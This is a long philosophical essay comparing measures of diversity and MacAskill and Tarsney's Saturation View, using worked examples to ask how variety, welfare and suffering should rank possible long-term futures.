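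MacAskill therefore accepts that copies add value. A second exact copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, and so does a copy that differs only in the colour of a cup. Each further copy of either kind adds less value as very similar lives accumulate. This avoids the odd result in the table, but it requires a way to tell how similar two lives are.

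## How can the variety of a future be measured?

A future containing a villager and a mind unlike any that exists today has far more variety than one containing two lives that differ only in the colour of a cup. Economists and ecologists have spent decades developing formulas to measure variety, mostly to help conservationists decide which species to protect. These formulas work for any collection of things, so we can also apply them to kinds of life.

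Suppose two small futures, Close and Spread, each contain equal numbers of three kinds of people. Close has violinists, cellists and deep-sea divers. Spread has violinists, deep-sea divers and mathematicians. For simplicity, assume violinists and cellists are 90% alike and any other two kinds have nothing in common. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, violinists and cellists are then 0.1 apart, and every other pair is 1 apart.

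### Adding up what each kind contributes

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, calculates the diversity of a collection from the distances between pairs of its members:

V(S) = the largest value, over every kind *i* in S, of V(S∖*i*) + *d*(*i*, S∖*i*)

To find V(S), the diversity of the set S of kinds in a future, we remove one kind *i*, find the diversity of the remaining set S∖*i*, and add *d*(*i*, S∖*i*), the distance from *i* to the nearest remaining kind. We repeat this for each kind in S and keep the highest result. A set with only one kind has a fixed diversity, which we set to 1 here.

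In Spread, the violinists, divers and mathematicians each add 1, so the total is 3. In Close, the cellists add only 0.1, so the total is 2.1.

Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, start from features instead of distances. The measure they introduced in 2002 is

*v*(S) = Σ *λ*_f, over every feature *f* that at least one kind in S has

where *λ*_f is the weight of the feature and is never negative. Each feature counts once, however many kinds have it. Whales and rhinos, for example, add less diversity together than separately, because both are mammals. Suppose that violinists and cellists share features with a total weight of 0.9, that each also has features of its own worth 0.1, and that every other kind has features of its own worth 1. Close then scores 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 2.1, and Spread scores 3.

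The scores match Weitzman's because the features are nested, like the categories in a family tree. Nehring and Puppe prove that features must nest in this way for every new kind to add exactly its distance from its nearest relative. When features overlap instead, the two measures can disagree. In one trio of kinds, one sings and swims, one sings and paints, and one swims and paints. In another, all three sing, and one also swims, one paints and one carves. If each activity has a weight of 0.5, the trios score 1.5 and 2 on Nehring and Puppe's measure. But any two kinds in either trio share exactly one activity, so all the distances are 0.5. Distances between pairs therefore can't distinguish the trios, and Weitzman's formula gives both a score of 2.

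Nehring and Puppe also point out that, on Weitzman's formula, a kind can add more variety to a larger collection than to a smaller one. Suppose hermits, villagers and city-dwellers are at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale of sociability. City-dwellers add 1 to the variety of a world of villagers but 2 to that of a world of villagers and hermits, even though villagers are their nearest relatives in both. This can't happen on Nehring and Puppe's measure, where a new kind adds only the features that the collection lacked.

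### Weighing kinds by their numbers

Neither measure takes account of how many people belong to each kind. One diver among 10^39 violinists would add as much diversity as an even split between the two. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, a paper from 2012, propose a measure that includes these numbers. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of the population that belongs to kind *i*, and let Zᵢⱼ be the likeness between kinds *i* and *j*, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The ordinariness of kind *i* is its average likeness to a person picked at random:

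(Z*p*)ᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ × *p*ⱼ, over every kind *j*

The diversity of the population is then

D = [Σ *p*ᵢ × (Z*p*)ᵢ^(*q*−1)]^(1/(1−*q*)), over every kind *i* that is present

The user chooses *q*, which can be 0 or any positive number. Rare kinds matter most when *q* is 0, and common kinds matter more as *q* rises. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, so we use the value it approaches as *q* nears 1. At *q* = 2, D is 1 divided by the average likeness of two people picked at random. D is an *effective number* of kinds, so a score of 18 means that a population is as diverse as one with 18 equally common and totally different kinds.

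In Close, the ordinariness of violinists is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63. Cellists have the same ordinariness, and divers have about 0.33. The average of the three is 0.533, so D is about 1.88 at *q* = 2. Spread scores 3 for every *q*. The ranking can change if 98% of the people in Spread are violinists, 1% are divers and 1% are mathematicians.

| Future | Weitzman | Nehring and Puppe | Leinster and Cobbold, *q* = 0 | Leinster and Cobbold, *q* = 2 |
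|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, equal numbers | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Spread, equal numbers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Spread, 98% violinists | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.04 |

The lopsided version of Spread is more diverse than Close if *q* is below about 0.2 and less diverse if *q* is higher. Such reversals are common in nature. Leinster and Cobbold cite data on animals at 16 seabed sites off Norway, where which site is more diverse depends on *q* for at least 53 of the 120 pairs. They recommend comparing populations at every value of *q*, but ranking futures would sometimes require choosing a single value.

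It is hard to say what would make one choice of *q* correct. Nehring and Puppe complain that nobody has explained whether *q* describes a fact about the world or somebody's taste. They suggest imagining a tourist who sees a fixed number of randomly chosen animals. A tourist who sees more animals is less likely to miss a rare kind, so rare kinds matter more. This makes sense for a nature reserve, but a galactic future has no visitor who sees all of it, and if it did, the visitor's enjoyment of its variety would already count as welfare.

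Measures that use population shares also imply that adding people can reduce diversity. Another million violinists would make the lopsided version of Spread even less diverse, however happy they were. A theory that rewarded this kind of diversity directly could therefore treat a happy person's existence as partly a loss, just because many similar people already existed.

### Scoring the example futures

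The measures disagree much more when there are many kinds of life. Suppose that any two kinds in the example futures are 1% alike, and that each kind has the same number of people. For Nehring and Puppe's scores below, suppose also that the 1% is a single feature common to everyone.

| Future | Kinds | Weitzman, and Nehring and Puppe | Leinster and Cobbold, any *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bliss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
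| Conscious paperclip | 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Common-sense utopia | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99 |
| Varied | 10^12 | 9.9 × 10^11 | 100 |

The varied future is a hundred million times as diverse as common-sense utopia on the first two measures, but only 1% more diverse on Leinster and Cobbold's. Their measure can't rise above 100, however many kinds there are, because any two people are at least 1% alike. If that minimum were one part in a trillion, the varied future would score 5 × 10^11 and common-sense utopia just under 10,000. The comparison therefore depends on exactly how much two very different lives have in common, which nobody knows how to measure.

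Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting distances into likenesses with the formula Z = *e*^(−*ud*), where *d* is the distance and *u* is a constant that the user chooses. A larger *u* makes every pair of kinds less alike. They see the choice of *u* as a choice of perspective. All eucalyptus species look nearly identical to someone considering the whole history of life on Earth, but someone comparing two eucalyptus forests needs a finer scale.

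To rank futures, we also have to decide what counts as a kind. In *What to Preserve?*, Weitzman (1993) admits that it isn't clear whether conservationists should measure diversity among individuals, species or ecosystems. Leinster and Cobbold's measure can avoid part of this problem, because it needs only a way to compare individuals. They used it on gut microbes, most of which have no agreed species, by comparing DNA sequences directly. In principle, we could compare lives without sorting them into kinds, but we would still have to choose whether to compare whole lives or single experiences.

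### Worthless variety

Two screens of random static almost never match, but filling the galaxies with static would waste them. *Measuring Diversity* (2024), a later paper with a similar title to Leinster and Cobbold's, proposes three conditions for a good measure: diversity should rise when the objects move further apart, it should change smoothly as the distances change, and a duplicate should add less than any non-duplicate would in its place. By the last condition, replacing a library's second copy of *Hamlet* with a book of random letters makes the collection more diverse. This is plausible for diversity, but it isn't clear that it makes the library better.

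If each new pattern adds even a tiny amount of value, the patterns together could outweigh everything else. On Bostrom's figure of 10^17 operations per second for a human mind, simulating a person for a century takes about 3 × 10^26 operations. If a random pattern takes a thousand operations to produce, the same number of operations could produce 3 × 10^23 patterns. If each pattern counts as a new kind and adds a trillionth as much value as a good life, together they would be worth 300 billion good lives.

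Nehring and Puppe's measure lets us give worthless features a weight of zero. Nehring and Puppe also discuss a way to exclude artificial features without judging each one. If body weight matters, for example, they allow "weighs between 3 and 5 kilograms" but not "weighs an odd number of grams". When two animals share a relevant body-weight feature, any animal whose weight lies between theirs must have it too. This rule excludes contrived categories but not static, because "the top left corner is bright" is a natural feature of a screen.

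We could instead measure similarity by what a viewer notices, so that all screens of static count as much the same. Or we could count variety only among lives or experiences that are good for someone. Static would then add nothing unless somebody enjoyed it, and a trillion people each enjoying a different screen of static would add little variety if their experiences were similar. Both solutions require a judgement about which differences matter.

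### Can likeness be neutral? The case of biodiversity

The Convention on Biological Diversity, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, begins by recognising "the intrinsic value of biological diversity". Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, cite this as evidence that many people think diversity is good in itself. To rank futures by their diversity, we need to know which quantity this value depends on.

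Measuring variety by genetic distance can favor protecting a safer species over a more endangered one. Weitzman applied the 1992 formula to the world's fifteen species of crane, using distances based on differences in their DNA. The whooping crane had an estimated 35% chance of dying out in the wild within fifty years, against 1% for the sandhill crane. But a small improvement in the sandhill crane's chance of survival would add about two and a half times as much expected diversity as an equal improvement in the whooping crane's, because the whooping crane has several close relatives and the sandhill crane has none.

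Elliott Sober argued that the value of diversity can't fully explain why some environmentalists are so upset by the loss of any species, since losing one of many should be only a small loss. Weitzman's results support part of this argument. Losing the whooping crane would reduce diversity only slightly if its relatives survived, but losing both species of crowned crane would remove a whole branch of the crane family. Weitzman also says that people who want to save the whooping crane because it is beautiful or majestic value something other than diversity.

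But it isn't obvious why a difference in DNA should make the world better. Two cranes might differ in stretches of DNA that have no effect on how they look or live. Weitzman used genetic distances mainly because scientists had already measured them, and said physical or behavioural differences would also work if somebody quantified them. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) lists other options, such as the share of evolutionary history that two species have in common.

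Assumptions about how similar species are can reverse a diversity ranking. Leinster and Cobbold compare butterflies of six species in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest with those living below it. If all species count as equally different, the canopy is more diverse at *q* = 2, scoring about 3.7 against 3.2. But 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus. If species in the same genus count as 50% alike, the canopy scores only 2.4, and the butterflies below it score 2.8. Leinster and Cobbold acknowledge that the 50% figure is arbitrary, but it is also arbitrary to assume that related species have nothing in common.

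Their answer to the charge of arbitrariness is that "diversity is subjective", because it depends on which characteristics we think are important. The genomes of different malaria parasite strains look almost identical, but they differ in the small part that determines how the immune system recognises them, which is the part a vaccine designer would care about. The comparison can be factual, but the choice of what to compare depends on a purpose. When we rank whole futures, the purpose is to find out what is good.

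We can decide that friendships, kinds of joy and forms of art are important differences between lives before we know how good any particular future is, so measuring variety this way isn't circular. But we couldn't then use a varied future's high score as independent evidence that it is better than uniform bliss, because we chose the differences that produced the score.

Baum and Owe try to avoid such choices by asking about kinds of objects we know nothing about, except that they differ from each other. In their thought experiment, the universe is about to be destroyed and only a small capsule will survive. It can hold either three blarghs or one blargh, one criftula and one dombit. Baum and Owe prefer one of each, even if a random process fills the capsule and nobody will ever see inside. They conclude that some diversity is good in itself, though perhaps only weakly.

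The preference may come from curiosity about what is in the capsule. It also seems to weaken once we learn more about the objects. If they were three pages of random letters, many people wouldn't care whether the pages matched. When Baum and Owe imagine three people in excruciating pain, they tentatively prefer that all three have the same kind of pain. So even people who value diversity in unknown objects may want to know what the objects are before deciding how much diversity matters.

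Another argument against valuing diversity is that making some people ill would make a healthy population more diverse. Baum and Owe reply that ill and healthy people differ in how much health they have, while people who value diversity usually have different types of thing in mind. A ranking of futures could use the same distinction and ignore how well lives go when measuring how alike they are, so that misery wouldn't count as welcome variety. Forethought's Saturation View does this, although MacAskill leaves open whether its distances between kinds of experience reflect real similarity or are only a mathematical device for producing plausible rankings.

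## Can one theory count both welfare and variety?

The total view considers welfare but not variety, and measures of diversity do the reverse. Adding a diversity score to total welfare doesn't work, because an extra happy violinist could then make a world full of violinists worse by lowering its diversity score. MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney developed the Saturation View, which avoids this problem. On this view, every happy life makes a future better, but it adds less when many similar lives already exist.

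The variable-value views that Tarsney and Thomas discuss also give extra lives diminishing value, but the decrease doesn't depend on the kind of life. Copies of the best life therefore still rank above a varied population that is slightly less happy.

*Replication Ethics* (Kent 2017) came closer to MacAskill's theory. Kent imagines a choice between running the rest of one dying person's life N times on computers and running the lives of N different people once each. No run affects anyone outside it, and nobody in one run knows about the others. *Replication inferiority* is Kent's term for the judgement that the N copies are worth less than the N different lives. *Replication futility* is the stronger judgement that N copies are worth no more than one.

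Kent then adds tiny faults, such as a patch of someone's vision that is briefly the wrong shade. No two runs are now identical, but it would be strange if such small faults made them much more valuable. Near-copies should therefore count almost exactly as copies do. To turn this into a theory, we need a way to measure the distance between lives and a rule for calculating value from welfare and distance. Kent asks for both but provides neither, and MacAskill later provides the rule.

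### A landscape of experiences

MacAskill compares the possible types of experience to the points on a colour wheel, with similar types close together. Each happy experience lights up its own point and the area around it. The brighter an area already is, the less another happy experience there adds.

Forethought's draft of 24 April 2026 defines the theory with these parts:

- **Types.** T is the set of all types. A type covers what an experience is like, such as its mood, complexity and content, but not how good it is.
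- **Distance.** *d*(*t*, *s*) is the distance between types *t* and *s*.
- **Intensity.** An experience of type *t* with positive welfare *u* adds *u* × κ(*d*(*t*, *s*)/R(*u*)) to the intensity at each point *s*. R(*u*) is its reach, which may be greater for better experiences. κ is 1 at the experience's own point and 0 at the edge of its reach and beyond. Adding this up for all good experiences gives the positive intensity, I⁺(*s*). The same sum for bad experiences gives the negative intensity, I⁻(*s*).
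- **Saturation.** φ converts intensity into brightness. It starts at 0 and keeps rising towards 1, but more and more slowly.
- **Cap density.** C(*s*) is the value available at point *s* when it is fully lit. The total over the whole landscape is finite.

The value of a world is then

V = ∫ C(*s*) φ(I⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ C(*s*) φ(I⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*)

where μ measures the size of each part of the landscape. In other words, we multiply brightness by the cap at every point, add up the results across the landscape, and subtract the total for suffering from the total for happiness. MacAskill treats the two symmetrically by default, but considers suffering the theory's hardest problem.

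The April draft is a first attempt. An earlier version discounted each experience by its similarity to others, but MacAskill dropped it because he thought it had serious problems. He and Tarsney plan a full academic paper, which he expects to differ from the draft in several ways.

### The nine-cell model

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells represent types of strong experience, and the central cell represents experiences with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01. A strong experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner type contributes to four cells and an edge type to six. A weak experience contributes only to the central cell. Every cap is 1, and φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1).

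Suppose total welfare is 8 at the top left corner, 6 at the top edge and −4 at the bottom right corner.

1. The 8 adds 2 to each of four cells.
2. The 6 adds 1 to each of six cells, including those four. Four cells now have a positive intensity of 3, and two have 1.
3. The −4 gives four cells a negative intensity of 1.
4. Since φ(3) = 0.75 and φ(1) = 0.5, the value is (4 × 0.75) + (2 × 0.5) − (4 × 0.5) = 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

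A world with only one type of experience lights at most six cells, and each cell's brightness stays below 1, so its value stays below 6. A world with all the outer types lights all nine cells, so its value can approach 9. For example, 600 units of welfare score 5.94 if they all belong to one edge type and 8.85 if they are divided equally among the eight outer types. With ten times as much welfare, the single type still scores only 5.99, while 20 units divided equally among the outer types score above 6.

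Variety hardly matters when there is little welfare. With 0.6 units in total, the single-type population scores 0.55 and the varied one 0.56. MacAskill thinks a realistic landscape would have at least trillions of trillions of cells, and that each experience would light only a minute fraction of them. A monoculture would then miss almost all the available value instead of a third.

### Scoring the example futures

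A simplified version of the theory can score the example futures. Treat each kind of life as a separate region of equal value, with no overlap between regions. If the people of one kind have a total welfare of W, their region contributes

K × W/(W + K)

where K is the limit on what one region can contribute. While W is far below K, the contribution is close to W, as on the total view. MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies (10^36) to get halfway to the limit. If each copy has welfare 100, K is 10^38. The last column of the table puts all barely good lives in a single region, for reasons explained below.

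| Future | Total view | Saturation | Saturation, barely good lives in one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 8 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^19 |
| Conscious paperclip | 10^40 | 9 × 10^38 | 9 × 10^38 |
| Uniform bliss | 10^41 | 10^38 | 10^38 |
| Varied | 8 × 10^40 | 8 × 10^40 | 8 × 10^40 |
| Barely-good | 10^42 | 5 × 10^41 | 10^38 |

The varied future is now 800 times as good as uniform bliss. But the conscious paperclip future is also about nine times as good as uniform bliss, because its mildly contented workers come in ten designs and the blissful copies in only one. Someone who finds this absurd could say that the ten designs are so alike that they share a region, which would put uniform bliss very slightly ahead. They could also say that blissful lives cover a wider area. The theory allows either answer, so the ranking depends on how far apart different lives are and how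 wide an area each one covers, which nobody has worked out.

The ranking also depends on K. If K is above about 4 × 10^41, uniform bliss is better than the varied future, as on the total view. If K is below about 8 × 10^19, even common-sense utopia is better than uniform bliss.

In Forethought's follow-up to the draft, MacAskill suggests that variety might be a public good, something that benefits everyone but that nobody has enough reason to provide alone. If each person picks the best life for themselves, they may all pick the same one. People who value variety might therefore agree to live differently from one another, much as people who each prefer to drive might agree to fund a railway.

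### Blocking the Repugnant Conclusion

MacAskill also wants the theory to escape the Mere Addition Paradox. He accepts its two moves, adding happy people and then making everyone equal at a higher average, only when they don't reduce variety, so he replaces the principles behind them with narrower ones:

- *Addition*: making everyone better off and adding more happy people doesn't make a world worse, provided the original people keep their types.
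- *Equality*: if the same people exist with the same types, a more equal world with higher average welfare is better.

In the nine-cell model, a population with 10^49 people of each outer type, all with welfare 10, scores very close to 9. Making them all slightly happier and adding 10^100 people with welfare 0.001, who contribute only to the central cell, raises the score a little. The next step in the paradox would give everybody a barely good life. But people of the outer types can't have barely good lives without changing type, so the Equality principle doesn't apply. If everyone moved to the central type, the score would fall below 1, however many people there were.

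The theory also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because in a finite population adding a happy person always raises the score and adding a miserable one always lowers it. A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's follow-up said the average view already has most of the advantages MacAskill lists. But that view implies the Sadistic Conclusion and favours copies of the best life.

A theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and still rank a barely-good future far above common-sense utopia. The conclusion is about *every* population of excellent lives, so one exception refutes it. In the last column of the table, the barely-good future still scores about 10^18 times as much as common-sense utopia. To reverse that ranking, we would have to claim that all possible barely good lives together are worth less than 8 × 10^19. Another LessWrong commenter argued similarly, with smaller numbers, that 10^20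 barely good lives, all sufficiently different, could be better than ten million extremely good ones.

### Is the key assumption rigged?

Everything in the last few paragraphs depends on what MacAskill calls *low-welfare confinement*, the assumption that barely good experiences can never produce as much value as better ones can. This could be because they exist only in a small part of the landscape, or because their reach is too small to cover most of it. Without the assumption, the barely-good future scores 5 × 10^41 and comes first in the table.

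Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "philosophical wishful thinking". Lammens argues that, for all we know, barely good lives could be more diverse than excellent ones, and that MacAskill assumes otherwise only to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

MacAskill's first reply is that the landscape can express our considered judgements about which variety is worth having, without having to describe independent facts about similarity. A future in which nothing is more than mildly pleasant would seem to be missing something, however many mild pleasures it contained, so mild pleasures can't light the whole landscape.

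This is a legitimate way to build a moral theory, but it weakens one of the arguments for the theory. MacAskill says that a major reason to accept the Saturation View is that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If the landscape's shape comes partly from the judgement that the conclusion is false, avoiding it is no evidence that the theory is true. Cosmos Institute similarly objects that a theorist who draws the map and sets the measurements to fit certain intuitions will get those intuitions back.

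The second reply is that some kinds of experience may never be barely pleasant. A bike ride can be, but MacAskill doubts that a creative insight or a sense of the sublime can. He also can't think of many experiences that are only ever barely pleasant. If he is right, barely good experiences cover less of the landscape. But they might still cover 99% of it, in which case the theory would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only for populations that scored within 1% of the best possible.

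MacAskill also argues that the barely good range of welfare is tiny compared with the range above it, and so probably contains little variety. This argument is hard to reconcile with the rule that welfare isn't part of a type. If two experiences can differ in welfare and still belong to the same type, a wider range of welfare doesn't by itself provide more types.

A later commenter on Forethought's forum post suggests that increasingly complex computations could produce endlessly many distinct experiences. If each counted in full, enough people whose joys barely exceeded their suffering could outweigh any paradise. MacAskill's formula prevents this because the caps add up to a finite total, so all but a finite number of equally large regions must be worth almost nothing. But this again raises the question of whether the limit has any justification apart from the results it gives.

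A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why each region's value has a ceiling, when a logarithm would also give diminishing returns. If each cell's score were the base-10 logarithm of its intensity, the population of 10^49 people of each outer type would score about 450, and about 10^453 barely good lives would score higher. MacAskill answers that there is only a limited amount of valuable territory to fill. A ceiling also keeps tiny chances of enormous value from dominating every decision. The reader isn't convinced, and thinks an impartial observer would be just as glad of each new happy person.

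### Lives or experiences?

Confinement is harder to defend if the value-bearers are whole lives. Someone who falls in love, makes a great discovery and also suffers terribly could have a life that is only just worth living. Parfit called these "rollercoaster" lives. They can be as varied as excellent lives, so a large enough population of them could cover most of the landscape. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this as an objection to the whole theory.

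MacAskill sees two solutions. One is to keep lives as the units and deny that rollercoaster lives have the kind of diversity that matters. The other, which he prefers, is to count experiences or other "welfare-events", such as achievements and satisfied preferences. Counting welfare-events means accepting a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which the larger population has rollercoaster lives. MacAskill doesn't find this version repugnant, and is commissioning research into whether other people do.

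In the nine-cell model, the value of such a population depends on whether its pains are alike. Suppose each person has one joy worth 10 and one pain worth −9, and the joys are spread over all eight outer types. If every pain belongs to the same corner type, the score approaches 9 − 4 = 5 as the population grows. If the pains are as varied as the joys, it approaches 0. Bliss of a single corner type scores below 4, however much of it there is. So a large population of lives barely worth living, with varied joys and uniform pains, can score higher than one in which everyone is blissful in the same way.

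MacAskill's main reason for counting experiences rather than lives is that counting lives would favour "weirdos" over "normies". If an accountant's life resembles millions of others and a hermit's resembles none, a small benefit to the hermit could be better than a large benefit to the accountant, even if the accountant were worse off. Counting experiences reduces the problem, because an unusual life may be made up of ordinary experiences in an unusual order. But it doesn't help if the hermit has experiences that nobody else has.

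Kent had a similar worry. Under any measure of distance, some groups of living people could be worth less because they resemble one another. Kent suggests that a sensible measure might put any two people alive today infinitely far apart, but isn't sure this could be extended to worker ants, cows or the inhabitants of a settled universe. If the space of possible lives is limited in the mathematical sense of being compact, a large enough population must contain two lives as close together as you like.

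### Does the theory favour inequality?

A commenter named Vitalik described a world in which a billion people have equal, moderately good lives. The Saturation View could imply that we should give any extra resources to just one of them, who would become the world's only tycoon. MacAskill accepts this, but only if the extra resources also make the tycoon's life different in kind. He says inequality is never an improvement if variety stays the same.

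That is true in the nine-cell model when everyone has the same type, but not when types differ, even if nobody changes type. Suppose a hundred people of the top left type have welfare 8 each, and one person of the bottom right type has 12. Total welfare is 812, and the world scores 6.23. If everyone instead has 8.1, total welfare rises to 818.1 and inequality disappears, but the score falls to 5.99. It falls because the lone person's loss dims cells that were far from full brightness, while the others' gains add little to cells that were already almost fully lit.

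This is also a counterexample to the Equality principle, which the nine-cell model satisfies according to the draft. The model still blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because barely good lives can't score above 1. But MacAskill's explanation of the paradox was that its principles are fine once we hold types fixed, and the example shows that the Equality principle needs further restriction.

### When more bliss adds almost nothing

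A newsletter reader gives a more extreme example. If many people have already enjoyed a certain kind of perfect bliss, giving it to countless others could be worth less than giving one person the first M&M anyone has ever tasted. The reader considers this much worse than the original Repugnant Conclusion.

If the nine-cell model starts with four million units of bliss at the top left corner and nothing anywhere else, adding another four million units of the same bliss would raise the score by about 0.000002. Adding a single new pleasure worth 0.04 at the opposite corner instead would raise it by about 0.03, roughly 15,000 times as much.

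MacAskill's reply to cases like this is that saturation should begin only when there are astronomical numbers of similar experiences. He suggests functions such as

φ(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*^*k*)^(1/*k*)

With *k* = 10, brightness rises almost exactly in proportion to intensity until at least halfway to the limit, where it falls short by only about one part in 10,000. Extra bliss therefore keeps nearly all its value for much longer, but then loses it more steeply. When intensity doubles from 2 to 4, brightness rises by 0.13 on the original function but by only 0.0001 on this one. The M&M case arises only in far larger populations, but the imbalance in those populations is greater.

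Arrhenius's impossibility theorems imply that any theory of this sort must give up some plausible principle. MacAskill notes that the Saturation View violates the principle that, in every situation, some benefit is large enough to outweigh a small loss to a badly-off person. In a world that already scores 8.99 out of 9, no benefit can add more than 0.01, so none can outweigh a loss that lowers the score by more than 0.01. MacAskill would keep the principle only for benefits in regions where they can still add much value.

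### How much do distant lives matter?

Like any theory that values variety, the Saturation View violates separability, but MacAskill argues that the violation is milder than on other theories. If two populations light completely separate parts of the landscape, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. In the nine-cell model, populations always overlap because every type lights the centre, but in a vast landscape most small populations wouldn't overlap.

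The formula also shows what happens when a small, happy population joins a very large one. The increase in value is approximately

ΔV ≈ Σ *u*ᵢ × *m*(*t*ᵢ), over every new experience *i*

where *u*ᵢ is its welfare and *m*(*t*ᵢ) is the value of one more unit of welfare of that type, given what already exists. This resembles the total view, except that some types of welfare count for more than others. With φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), a unit of welfare adds a hundredth as much brightness where the intensity is 9 as it does in the dark.

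MacAskill's claim that the theory behaves like the total view at small scales is true only if *m* is nearly the same for every type when the landscape is dark. The nine-cell model meets this condition because it divides each experience's welfare among the cells the experience lights, but the full theory doesn't require this division. If a wonderful experience lit twice the area at the same strength, each unit of its welfare would count double, even in a village.

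Parfit's objection about ancient Egypt still applies, but only to lives like those of the Egyptians. MacAskill doesn't mind this, because he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new if history had already contained trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society.

Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, apply a stricter standard to a different theory, which adds up the average welfare of each generation. They argue that it avoids only the most literal version of the Egyptian objection, because the value of adding a life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. By that standard, the Saturation View, which Tarsney has since helped to develop, doesn't avoid the objection either.

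Tobias Häberli, another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks MacAskill understates the problem. If enough similar people exist elsewhere, someone's deep, meaningful and happy life adds almost nothing. We may never know whether distant aliens have such lives, yet the answer could radically change the value of what we do. Pointing out that this happens only with enormous numbers does little to answer the objection, because the Repugnant Conclusion also involves enormous numbers, and MacAskill treats it as a serious objection to the total view.

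MacAskill's most speculative response is that a person and their distant near-copies may be parts of one life. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity with the right kind of cause. If we drop the requirement about causes, you are psychologically continuous with anyone whose mind is similar enough to yours, wherever they are. Few people expect separability to hold within a single life. Chappell argues in *Value Holism* that the value of having a child, for example, may depend on whether you already have one. But a parent remembers the first child and lives with both, while near-copies in different galaxies know nothing of one another.

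A commenter on *The Reified Referent* proposes a way to count variety while holding that only welfare matters. People might want to actually be unlike everyone else, not just to believe they are. On a preference-satisfaction theory, a varied world would then be better for the people in it. However, designers could create copies with no wish to be different, and sameness would then not make the uniform bliss future any worse.

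## When is a populated future worse than an empty one?

None of the seven example futures contains a life that goes badly overall. A real civilisation spread across the galaxies probably would, and if even a billionth of 10^39 lives went badly, that would be far more people than have ever lived. Whether such a future is better than the empty one depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Some philosophers think no amount of happiness is enough.

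### How much weight to give suffering

People who add up welfare usually give happiness and suffering equal weight. Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) describes a simple version in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a life never lived as 0. A future is then worse than an empty one if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones.

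Others give suffering more weight. Mogensen notes that a positive critical level has roughly this effect. With c = 5, adding one life at 50 and another at −50 makes a future worse by 10. A more direct method is to multiply all negative welfare by a weight *w*. If a share *p* of N lives have welfare −*s* and the rest average *h*, the value of the future is

V = N × [(1 − *p*)*h* − *wps*]

which falls below zero when *p* is greater than *h*/(*h* + *ws*).

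In the varied future, *h* is 80. Suppose some of its people instead live in constant agony, at −100. If happiness and suffering have equal weight, the future becomes worse than the empty one when more than 44% of its people are in agony. If suffering has a weight of 100, this happens at about 0.8%. So if 1% of the people are in agony, the varied future keeps 98% of its value with equal weights, but is worse than the empty one when suffering has a weight of 100.

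It is hard to say what would justify a particular weight. If −100 is as bad for a person as 100 is good, anyone who applies a weight of 100 must refuse trades on other people's behalf that those people would accept within their own lives. Supporters of such a weight can reply that the person who suffers within a single life also gets the happiness. Opinion surveys don't settle the matter either. MacAskill has cited one as evidence that people's judgements about creating happy and unhappy lives are symmetrical, but *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* argues that there is popular support for significant asymmetries.

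### If happy lives add nothing

Knutsson (2024) holds that positive welfare doesn't exist, so the best population is an empty one. The idea goes back to the Epicureans, who thought of pleasure as the absence of pain and trouble. In 1998 Christoph Fehige applied it to preferences, comparing a person whose preferences are all satisfied to a full barrel of water. Taking out a glass leaves the barrel less full, but nothing can make it fuller. On this view, a perfect life is only as good as never existing, and one frustrated preference makes it slightly worse.

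Clark Wolf's theory, which Knutsson admires, ranks outcomes by how little misery they contain and uses other values only to break ties. The empty future, the two paperclip futures and the uniform bliss future contain no misery, so they tie for first. A tie-breaker that favoured happiness would put uniform bliss ahead of the other three. If even excellent lives include some pain, common-sense utopia comes next, followed by the far more populous varied future. The barely-good future comes last, because its 10^42 people all live with tedium and discomfort.

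The standard objection to the view that only suffering counts comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who in 1958 imagined a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. On that view, using the weapon would make the world better, provided it also killed every animal that can suffer. Many philosophers take this as a refutation. Knutsson thinks an empty world is best, and so doesn't count this implication against a theory.

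Many people are drawn to a milder view, the *procreation asymmetry*. On this view, adding a miserable life makes things worse, but adding a happy one makes them neither better nor worse. This seems to make extinction desirable, since some future people will be miserable and the happy ones won't count. Mogensen argues that it doesn't. Compare three outcomes:

- Alone: one person exists, with welfare 5.
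- Modest: two more people exist, each with welfare 1.
- Mixed: the same two extra people exist, but one has −1 and the other has 5.

Mixed seems better than Modest, because one person gains 4 and the other loses only 2. The asymmetry implies that Alone isn't better than Modest. So Alone can't be better than Mixed, because then it would be better than Modest too. A happy life can therefore cancel out the badness of a miserable one without being good in itself. But the same reasoning lets happy lives cancel out good things, so supporters of the asymmetry will also struggle to show that survival is better than extinction.

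David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He holds that avoiding pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists. Mogensen points out that Benatar accepts a painless life of mild pleasure as no worse than never existing. A life with great joy and a little pain seems better than that one, so it can't be worse than never existing. To reject this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth suffering at one time for greater happiness at another.

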